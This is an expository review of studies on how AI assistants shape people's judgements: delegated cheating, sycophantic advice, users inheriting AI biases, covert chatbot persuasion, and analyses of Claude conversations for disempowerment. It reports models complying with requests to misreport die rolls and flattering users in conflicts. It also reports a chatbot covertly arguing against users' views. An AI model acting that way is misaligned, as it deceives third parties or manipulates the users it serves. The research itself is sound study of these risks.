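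Conversational assistants take instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter described their own instructions as asking for some dishonesty. That is close to the result for explicit rules and far below the result for the dial. They also asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from AI ones. So instructions in ordinary language don't necessarily have the same effect as a vague goal. This may be because it is hard to tell someone how to report a die roll without making clear whether to lie, while a request for a polite excuse leaves much more for the assistant to decide.

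AI agents were more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Many human agents reported honestly instead, although they lost money by refusing. The difference was similar but smaller when the researchers replaced the die rolls with a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating.

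Someone who gives a vague or dishonest instruction to another person can often rely on that person's limits. The 2023 and 2024 models tested had few limits that applied to die rolls, though newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was to state the missing limit at the end of the user's request, telling the model that it was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. More general reminders about honesty worked less well.

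### Advice that takes the user's side

People also consult assistants after they have acted, to ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every writer at fault, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

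The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read an AI's reply. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned whether the AI took the participant's side.

On seven-point scales, participants whose AI took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, was 1.45 and 0.49 points lower. But they rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the AI more. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published under the same title, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that a single conversation can make people less willing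 to repair a conflict.

The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This suggests how an assistant can change a user's verdict without changing their standards. Someone may believe they owe an apology whenever they hurt a friend, and still not apologise because the friend's feelings never came up.

Participants may also have lowered their standard for when an apology is due. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask about a different conflict, preferably one that participants had not discussed with the AI.

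The two experiments compared a sycophantic AI with one that did not take the user's side, but neither included a group without AI. Some of the difference may therefore exist because the less agreeable AI made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. The results show that sycophancy matters, but not whether people who ask an AI end up worse off than they would have been without asking.

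### Sycophancy in 30 decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without AI, and its results were more reassuring. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 decisions from economics and related fields, such as how much to invest, how to estimate a tax bill and how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without help and others after a conversation of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

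The assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. If users had simply followed these, people who leaned in opposite directions would have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this in standard deviations, calling one direction "up" and the other "down":

change in gap = (change among those leaning up) − (change among those leaning down)

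The result was about −0.22 (−0.113 − 0.103). Both groups moved away from their initial leaning, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the gap to grow.

For some decisions, the researchers instructed the assistant to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. The share of considerations supporting that choice rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as without AI. The extra sycophancy cancelled the conversation's moderating effect but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

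Both sets of experiments found that a more sycophantic assistant leaves people closer to the view they started with. Their conclusions differ on whether that makes an assistant harmful overall, partly because they used different comparison groups. The decisions also differed. In a quarrel, the assistant knows only the user's side, and the user's self-image is at stake. In most of the 30 decisions, the assistant had a neutral description of the problem and could point out something the user had missed. In tasks that had a correct answer, its help improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

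Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic AI, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard assistant. The standard assistant was already fairly agreeable, so the findings are compatible if people like validation only up to a point.

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement when a decision has no correct answer. Suppose that, after talking to the assistant, people who planned to send the stranger most of the $3 send less, and people who planned to send nothing send a little. Each group may have heard a good point it had overlooked. Or both may have moved towards the amount the assistant treats as sensible. In that case, a less sycophantic assistant would pass on more of its own weighting of what matters, because it would spend less of the conversation repeating the user's.

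## What remains when the assistant is gone

Suppose a user plans to send the stranger nothing, but sends 50 cents after talking to an assistant. If the user then gives more than they used to when a colleague collects for charity the next month, without asking an assistant, they have probably kept something more general than the answer about the $3.

*Carryover* is any influence of an assistant that remains in the judgements people make without it. The simplest test for it is to remove the assistant and let people continue with the same kind of task. If they immediately return to judging as they did before, they were only deferring to its answers.

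Removing the assistant rules out copying, but people may still remember their earlier answers, as they could in Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up. A transfer test avoids this problem by using new cases that those answers don't cover. When Rahman and colleagues gave participants a new dilemma without an assistant, the shift in participants' value priorities had largely faded.

The new cases have to be similar enough to the old ones for the user to think of applying the criterion. A tenant who has learned from an assistant to count long journeys against a flat may do so with the next flat but not think of journey length when choosing a school for their children. A test that covered only schools would miss the change.

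### Estimating weights from many judgements

Researchers can also measure a person's weights without asking them to describe their priorities. In *policy capturing*, a person judges many cases that differ in known ways, and a regression estimates how much each feature counted. Doing this before and after someone uses an assistant shows whether their weights have changed.

Suppose a user rates four flats from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), then rates them again after a month of using an assistant.

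| Rent mark | Commute mark | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 81 | 79 |
| 8 | 4 | 67 | 63 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 59 |
| 4 | 4 | 41 | 39 |

The regression finds the numbers that best fit this equation:

rating = a + b₁ × rent mark + b₂ × commute mark

Before using the assistant, the user gave the two cheap flats an average of 74 and the two expensive ones an average of 46. That is a difference of 28 points for four marks, so b₁ is 7. The same calculation for commute gives a b₂ of 3, so rent has a weight of 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7. After using the assistant, b₁ is 5.5 and b₂ is 4.5, and the weight on rent has fallen to 0.55.

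The user ranks the four flats in the same order both times, so choices between them would have shown no change at all.

Four ratings are far too few in practice. If the user had re-rated the second flat at 71 instead of 63, perhaps because they were in a good mood, the estimated weight on rent would have been 0.65. A real study would need dozens of flats and a group of people who rated them twice without using an assistant in between. If that group's weight on rent also fell, by 0.05 over the month, the assistant could account for only 0.10 of the user's change.

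Reusens and colleagues used a similar method to estimate how much language models would pay for a harbour view. The main experiments on what people retain after using an AI have instead taken the AI away and tested whether its influence carries over to other tasks.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

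Some participants then saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Participants who had learned that dark meant positive saw "positive" above these ten samples, although most of the cells were light. In effect, the labels followed a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40% dark cells instead of 50%.

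In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. This shows only that people followed the AI. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also tested what happened after the AI was gone.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase |
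|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while people could see its labels and by 13 points after it was gone, so a little under half of the effect carried over. In the third experiment, almost all of the effect carried over. People rarely misclassified the other samples, so they were repeating the AI's particular mistake, not just being careless. Working alone first did not protect people from following the AI later.

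The researchers also tested for transfer by including five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the phase without AI. The rule from the practice phase gives no answer for these, but the AI's threshold does. People who had used the AI classified more of them in the direction of its bias. In the second experiment they averaged 2.91 out of five, compared with 2.15 for people who had not used it, and in the third the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. Guessing would give 2.5. The result in the second experiment is fairly weak because part of the gap came from people without AI leaning the other way.

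Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had been reading labels may have needed time to start looking carefully at the samples again, or they may have learned a new classification criterion from the AI. If they were only slow to readjust, their errors should have fallen during the second phase, but they did not clearly fall in the third experiment. Slow readjustment also doesn't explain why they classified the evenly split samples as the AI would have. Both findings fit the second explanation better, although the whole test took place in one sitting.

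The averages probably hide large differences between people. Individual error rates varied so widely that some participants seem to have repeated the AI's mistake nearly every time, while many others rarely or never did.

There is some evidence of the same thing in real medicine. Vicente and Matute's later paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. The clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

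### Whether warnings help

If people absorb an AI's threshold because they trust its labels, telling them that it makes mistakes might protect them. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with the same tissue task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In the first experiment, with 175 students, they told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

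| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third experiment: warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
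| Third experiment: never had AI | 4% | 6% |

People who read a warning made fewer errors after the AI had gone in all three experiments, but the evidence is less firm than the table suggests. In the first and third experiments, the difference between warned and unwarned people in this phase was small enough to be due to chance. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped in the third experiment because unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI, while warned people did not. This doesn't show that the warning made a difference, because the two groups could differ only slightly, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. The second experiment gives the best support, since warned people made significantly fewer errors over the task as a whole.

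The warnings had no detectable effect on the evenly split samples in the first two experiments. In the first, people who had read "20% wrong" classified 45% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, while people who had no accuracy figure classified 54% that way. If warnings stop people from adopting the AI's threshold, they should change these judgements too, so the warnings may only make people more careful with samples that have a clear answer.

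Knowing how often the AI was wrong was not enough to protect students from its errors either. In the first experiment, the students who received no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the actual rate was about 17%, but they followed its wrong labels most often. They may have noticed that the AI made mistakes without working out which samples it got wrong.

### Learning from a biased partner

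People can also pick up an AI's bias when they always answer before it does. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. An initial group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, which exaggerated the slight bias by calling 65% of new sets more sad.

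Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone, then 300 with the program. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and decided whether to change theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the initial answers, which people could not have copied because they gave them before seeing the program's answer for that set.

People chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 56.3% when working with the program. The bias grew from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last.

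When a human partner replaced the program, there was no reliable change (50.6% alone, 51.5% with the partner). People changed their answers 11% of the time when the partner disagreed, compared with 33% when the program disagreed. The human partners had less bias to pass on, having chosen "more sad" only about 55% of the time, so the difference may not mean that people learn more readily from machines.

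Glickman and Sharot gave two more groups false information about their partner to separate these explanations. People who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person chose "more sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block. People who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI did so 54.6% of the time. Both figures are well below the 61.4% for people who knew they were working with the program, so the strength of the program's bias and its label as an AI both seem to matter.

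Accurate advice carried over in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points on average, their own estimates rose about 2 points from their starting level. When they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

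These experiments tested new cases but did not remove the AI, since its answer always followed a moment later. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasted afterwards.

### A new standard or a false belief

Participants in these experiments did not learn the correct answers during the task, so the AI's answers were the closest thing they had to feedback. Someone who repeatedly sees a medical AI classify samples with 40% dark cells as positive might reasonably conclude that the disease can look like that. They have learned something false about an invented disease, but may not have changed their standards for what to believe. Glickman and Sharot similarly say that learning the bias of an AI that seems superior can be perfectly rational.

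The tissue task can't fully separate people's beliefs about the samples from the threshold they apply, because someone who believes that samples with 40% dark cells are positive is also using a lower threshold for calling a sample positive.

Some of the evidence fits the false-belief explanation. In the second experiment of Vicente and Matute (2023), people who thought the AI was more accurate made more of its errors. But the third experiment showed no such relationship. Its participants had learned the correct rule before they started, and 81% said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. Many seem to have kept the AI's threshold despite good reason to doubt it.

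False belief better explains the result of Glickman and Sharot's last experiment, which involved 100 people and the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, briefly viewed some of the generated pictures, and then chose again from other sets of faces. The share of white men among their choices rose from 32% to 38%, while people who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no reliable change. The question was about who holds the job, so participants may have treated the pictures as evidence of who does.

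In a follow-up study, researchers could tell participants exactly which samples the AI had misclassified. If participants had only believed a false fact, they should stop making the error at once. If they kept making it, the AI would have changed how they judge samples, independently of what they believe about the disease.

### From labels to reasons

None of the systems in these experiments was a conversational assistant. The tissue AI was a set of labels the researchers had written, the face program chose between two answers, and the dots algorithm produced a number. A person could learn a threshold from them only by noticing a pattern over many cases. A conversational assistant can state a criterion and argue for it in a single reply, which makes the criterion easier to adopt or reject.

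Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied an AI that gives reasons. They asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the specialists did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

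Both options were defensible, so a false belief about the correct answer is a less plausible explanation here than in the tissue task. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

People who give an assistant's reasons as their own may have adopted the standard behind them, or they may have needed something to say and used the argument they had just read. Giving the specialists a new dataset a month later, without the agent, would help show which. Those who had adopted the agent's approach would choose it again, even though a coin flip had decided which approach the agent used.

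### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, bias grew steadily over 300 judgements. If bias grew the same way over months of ordinary use, an assistant could change people's views a great deal without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this happens with political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

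Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of openly persuasive conversations remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different issues.

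Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into such conversations. Their result also counts against the idea that small, unnoticed influences inevitably add up. A likely reason for the result is that economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for help with a recipe or a letter, so many participants may have seen few of the arguments. This reflects how people really use chatbots, but the study provides less evidence about what happens when the influence is frequent.

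An assistant could influence people more often through its decision criteria than through its political arguments. If it always ranks a short commute above a low rent, it applies that ranking every time the user compares flats, without having to argue for it. People also tend to have views on economic policy already, whereas they form many of their criteria for flats or holidays only when they have to choose. So the small effect on political opinion doesn't show that the effect on criteria would be small, though it does mean that anyone who expects a large effect needs to demonstrate it over weeks of real use.

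A person's opinion about a policy can stay the same even if they change how much weight they give to the considerations behind it. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage because it might reduce employment could come to care much more about fairness and still oppose it. People can also keep an opinion but hold it less firmly. In experiments reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

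People can change how they act on a belief while the belief stays much the same. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans. They randomized who read about recent inflation and who talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving. Most of those who talked to it asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back.

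The conversations changed how people's expectations of inflation translated into planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their grasp of the economics largely unchanged. This change is close to what policy capturing measures, because it concerns how much an expectation counts in a decision, although the researchers estimated it across many people instead of for each person. A survey only of people's views on inflation would have missed most of the change.

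Even so, these people may simply have been following the advice to spend less.

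## How often people ask assistants to judge for them

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and sent people to the assistant, whereas logs of ordinary conversations show what people ask unprompted. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. About three quarters of these requests concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

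Sharma and colleagues used an earlier set of 1.5 million conversations to study the narrower question of how often talking to Claude might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, the category closest to criterion adoption. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because their method was very unlikely to detect it.

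### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The conversations took place on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates the three categories with someone deciding whether to quit a job. The assistant might distort their beliefs by giving them a false idea of how well other jobs would suit them. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to put pay or job titles above the creative fulfilment they really care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, which would distort their action if they sent it unchanged. The second case is a change of weights, and would count as criterion adoption if it lasted into later decisions.

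A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but actual harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interests.

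The researchers rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a mild case might be a user who asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says yes. A single confident answer can count as moderate if the stakes are high, as when an assistant tells a user to obey their parents and study engineering instead of art. In severe cases, the user treats the assistant's values as more authoritative than their own. One example in the rating instructions is a user who asks "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times.

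Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on these questions, such as requests for coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233. To check its ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as treating the assistant as an authority. The model matched this person's ratings 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

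That agreement is respectable for such a subjective task, but it can't establish how often something rare happens. The model rated about one conversation in 2,100 as having severe potential for distorted value judgements. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 4,200, half of its severe cases would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations would almost certainly not reveal the problem. The small model also misses cases; in a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

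| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted beliefs are the most common severe category, but moderate cases most often involve actions. In these cases, the user typically keeps asking the assistant what to do or say. Conversations with severe potential to distort a value judgement are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them daily.

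The rates differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although Anthropic's published chart shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The risk for someone who asks Claude about a quarrel with their partner is therefore much higher than the overall rates suggest.

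### "Am I wrong?"

A language model sorted the conversations with moderate or severe potential into groups and described each group. In the 7,883 conversations that might have distorted a value judgement, the assistant most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told users what to do, whether an action was right and what people deserved. Most of these verdicts were about people in the user's life, and many others were about the user's own behaviour.

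Users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer. They tended to ask for similar verdicts throughout a conversation. Conversations that might have distorted users' beliefs escalated more often, with the user building on each confirmation.

The rating instructions partly explain this pattern. They define the higher levels largely by how often a user seeks the assistant's judgement, and treat repeated pushback as a healthy sign that the user is working out their own values. A user who argued with every verdict would therefore be less likely to appear among the moderate and severe cases.

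Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which did not select conversations this way, found more resistance. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% across other topics. But Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

The instructions also exclude some ways an assistant can influence a user's standards. If an assistant only endorses a moral view the user has already expressed, the conversation doesn't count as a potential distortion of value judgement, even if the endorsement makes the user apply that view more widely. A conversation in which the user asks a practical question and absorbs a standard from the way the assistant answers would probably get a low rating too, because the user never asked for a judgement.

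### Why the method could hardly find a changed standard

The model detected evidence that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of the December conversations, and that actions had been distorted in 0.018%. In the clearest cases of distorted action, users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". The model detected no evidence of distorted value judgements.

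To detect a distorted value judgement, the model relied on signs such as a user expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation. But a person who has adopted the assistant's standard has no reason to regret a verdict that follows from it. If an assistant persuades someone that a partner who replies late is being disrespectful, that person will think the assistant helped them see the relationship clearly. They will regret the verdict only if they later return to their old standard or adopt another, and by then they may not reopen the conversation. The method is therefore best at finding people who have already rejected the assistant's standard.

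Sharma and colleagues also looked for real cases of distorted value judgement to test their model on and found none, so nobody knows whether it would recognise one. For beliefs and actions, they had revised the instructions until the model's classifications matched their own on a handful of real cases. They warn that their result is not evidence that distorted value judgement is absent.

One of the group descriptions comes close to criterion adoption. According to the description, users in conversations about spending, dating, gaming and other lifestyle choices frequently "adopted the AI's normative language and prescribed commitments as their own standards". A language model wrote this description, and the researchers noticed during development that such summaries did not always match the conversations. Even if it is accurate, it covers only what users said while the assistant was advising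 them, so it doesn't show whether they kept those standards afterward.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues applied the same distortion ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, for every kind of distortion.

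When there was evidence of actual distortion, users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still approved of their conversations more often than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average when an action or a value judgement seemed to have been distorted, which is almost bound to happen if the model identifies such cases based on users' regret.

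The result for value judgements also implies that the model flagged some cases in this sample, although it found none in the December conversations. These cases remain unconfirmed because there is no verified example to check the model against.

Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group, and they rate the whole conversation. A user may have liked the assistant's sympathy, or its explanation of a legal letter, and not cared about its verdict on their sister. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a less decisive reply. The ratings show that people who received these verdicts did not generally object to them at the time.

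Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts people's ratings during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then checked whether choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest would make disempowering ones more common. This had little effect in either direction, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly rewarded disempowering replies nor discouraged them.

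In one of the test's artificial conversations, a parent has turned off the television, their three-year-old is having a tantrum, and the parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Two replies recommend keeping the television off because giving in would teach the child that tantrums work. The first reply counts as disempowering because it issues instructions. The second adds that the parent knows their child best and asks how things are going, so it does not count as disempowering. The preference model scored the first reply higher, 1.25 to 0.56.

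The second reply leaves the decision more clearly with the parent. But a parent who accepts the reasoning in either reply learns the same rule, that a limit should hold even when enforcing it causes a scene, and can apply it to bedtime or sweets the next day. Measuring who makes the decision therefore doesn't show who supplied the criterion.

Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, particularly around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the only cause. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, and users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users may leave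 a thumbs-down for bad code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

### Assistants as oracles

Researchers can also study these habits by classifying each message by what the user asks for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call an assistant an *oracle* when a user treats it as an authority on a subjective personal question. They divide such questions into four tasks and, for each, contrast an oracle role with one that leaves the judgement to the user.

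| Task | Oracle role | Example | Paired role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | Asking for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | Asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | Asking for ways to identify fitness goals |
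| Writing | Ghost-writer | Asking for a text that cancels a plan | Editor | Asking for a warmer version of one's own draft |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, assigned each message one of these roles or none. Two people also labelled a sample of 219 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with them was 0.71 and 0.65, about the same as their agreement with each other. The categories are therefore usable, though people often disagree about which one fits.

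The researchers looked for the eight roles in about 68,000 messages from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, which they first narrowed to messages with some personal element. ThoughtTrace dates from 2026 and covers a range of models. Of the messages they analysed, 18% in WildChat and 38% in ThoughtTrace fitted one of the roles.

Users treated the assistant as an oracle in more than 90% of the messages about someone's motives or about right and wrong, compared with about 45% of those about choices and slightly more than half of those about writing. People rarely ask for several perspectives on whether they behaved badly, though they evidently find it natural to ask for several options when planning an evening.

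The frequency of these requests may reflect ordinary speech as much as dependence on AI. People also ask their friends "was I wrong?", and often want to talk it through. A user who types the same question may want a verdict, sympathy or a list of things to think about, and the classifier would label all three as requests for evaluation.

### Four years of donated messages

Public collections over-represent some kinds of users, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that lets people analyse their own chat histories. Fifty-two US adults used it on 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

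Users treated the assistant as an oracle in a steadily rising share of their subjective personal questions. Requests for a decision or an interpretation became more common, while requests for possible strategies became less common. Oracle requests also rose as a share of all messages, from 7.3% in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend is less certain. The increase could be due to chance, partly because the first period contains only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 from all 52 in the last.

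The increase in WildChat also depends on the comparison used. Requests for evaluation and interpretation increased relative to other personal questions, but only requests for interpretation clearly increased relative to all the messages analysed.

In the donated messages, which cover the last two years, the odds that a message asked the assistant to evaluate something rose by 49% a year in conversations about work and learning and by 31% a year in those about relationships. Requests for a decision rose only in work and learning. Because there were so few donors, a handful of heavy users could account for much of these increases.

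Before seeing their results, participants ranked the ways they had used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. Across the group, asking the assistant to decide ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the data. Using it to deliberate ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the data.

Some of this gap probably comes from the wording. The survey described deliberation as getting "more information to make a judgment", which could include looking up a company's sick-leave policy before deciding whether a manager had been unfair. The classifier counts a message as deliberation only if the user asks for considerations or perspectives, and excludes factual questions. So participants could have remembered their behaviour correctly and still appear to have overestimated how much they deliberated.

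After seeing the results, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four said less. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another said they handed over decisions mainly when stressed, and went back to working things out for themselves afterwards.

### More requests without more influence

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apologise to someone or ask for a raise. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The rest believed they were talking to another participant, but they were talking to one of the same AI models posing as a person.

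People who knew they were talking to an AI treated it as an oracle in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for people who thought their partner was human. The rates did not differ reliably in first messages (29.7% and 26.4%). The gap appeared only after the partner began to reply, so it may be due to how the partners wrote as well as what people believed about them.

The two groups changed their minds by almost the same amount, even though one asked for nearly twice as many verdicts. On the researchers' scale, people's leanings shifted by an average of 1.03 points after talking to the AI and 1.06 after talking to the supposed human. Individuals who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none (1.16 points versus 0.89), but they may have been more undecided to begin with.

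Assistants can also affect how often people make these requests. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week study that randomly assigned 1,015 people a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Users of the agreeable chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret people and situations, while users of the challenging one increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. The second trend suggests that people can want an assistant's verdict even when it doesn't flatter them.

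### What a request reveals

A classifier would label "Was I wrong to miss my friend's wedding for work?" a request for evaluation, regardless of what the user does with the answer. Suppose the assistant replies that they weren't wrong, because they had promised to make the work trip before the invitation arrived. The user may accept the verdict but still believe that friends come before work, in which case they have deferred on one answer. They may reject the verdict. Or they may adopt the rule that the earlier promise wins and follow it the next time two commitments clash.

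The oracle typology classes a user who asks only what to consider as making their own judgement, but that user can still pick up criteria from the reply. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants that recommended nothing still shifted people's value priorities, and CoTrace found that assistants contributed many requirements that users had not asked for.

Assistants also give verdicts that users didn't ask for. Cheng and colleagues rated the original replies in ThoughtTrace and found that Grok supplied a judgement, decision or script more often than the other models. The gap was wider when users had asked only for help with their own thinking. Counting requests can therefore overstate criterion adoption in some conversations and miss it in others.

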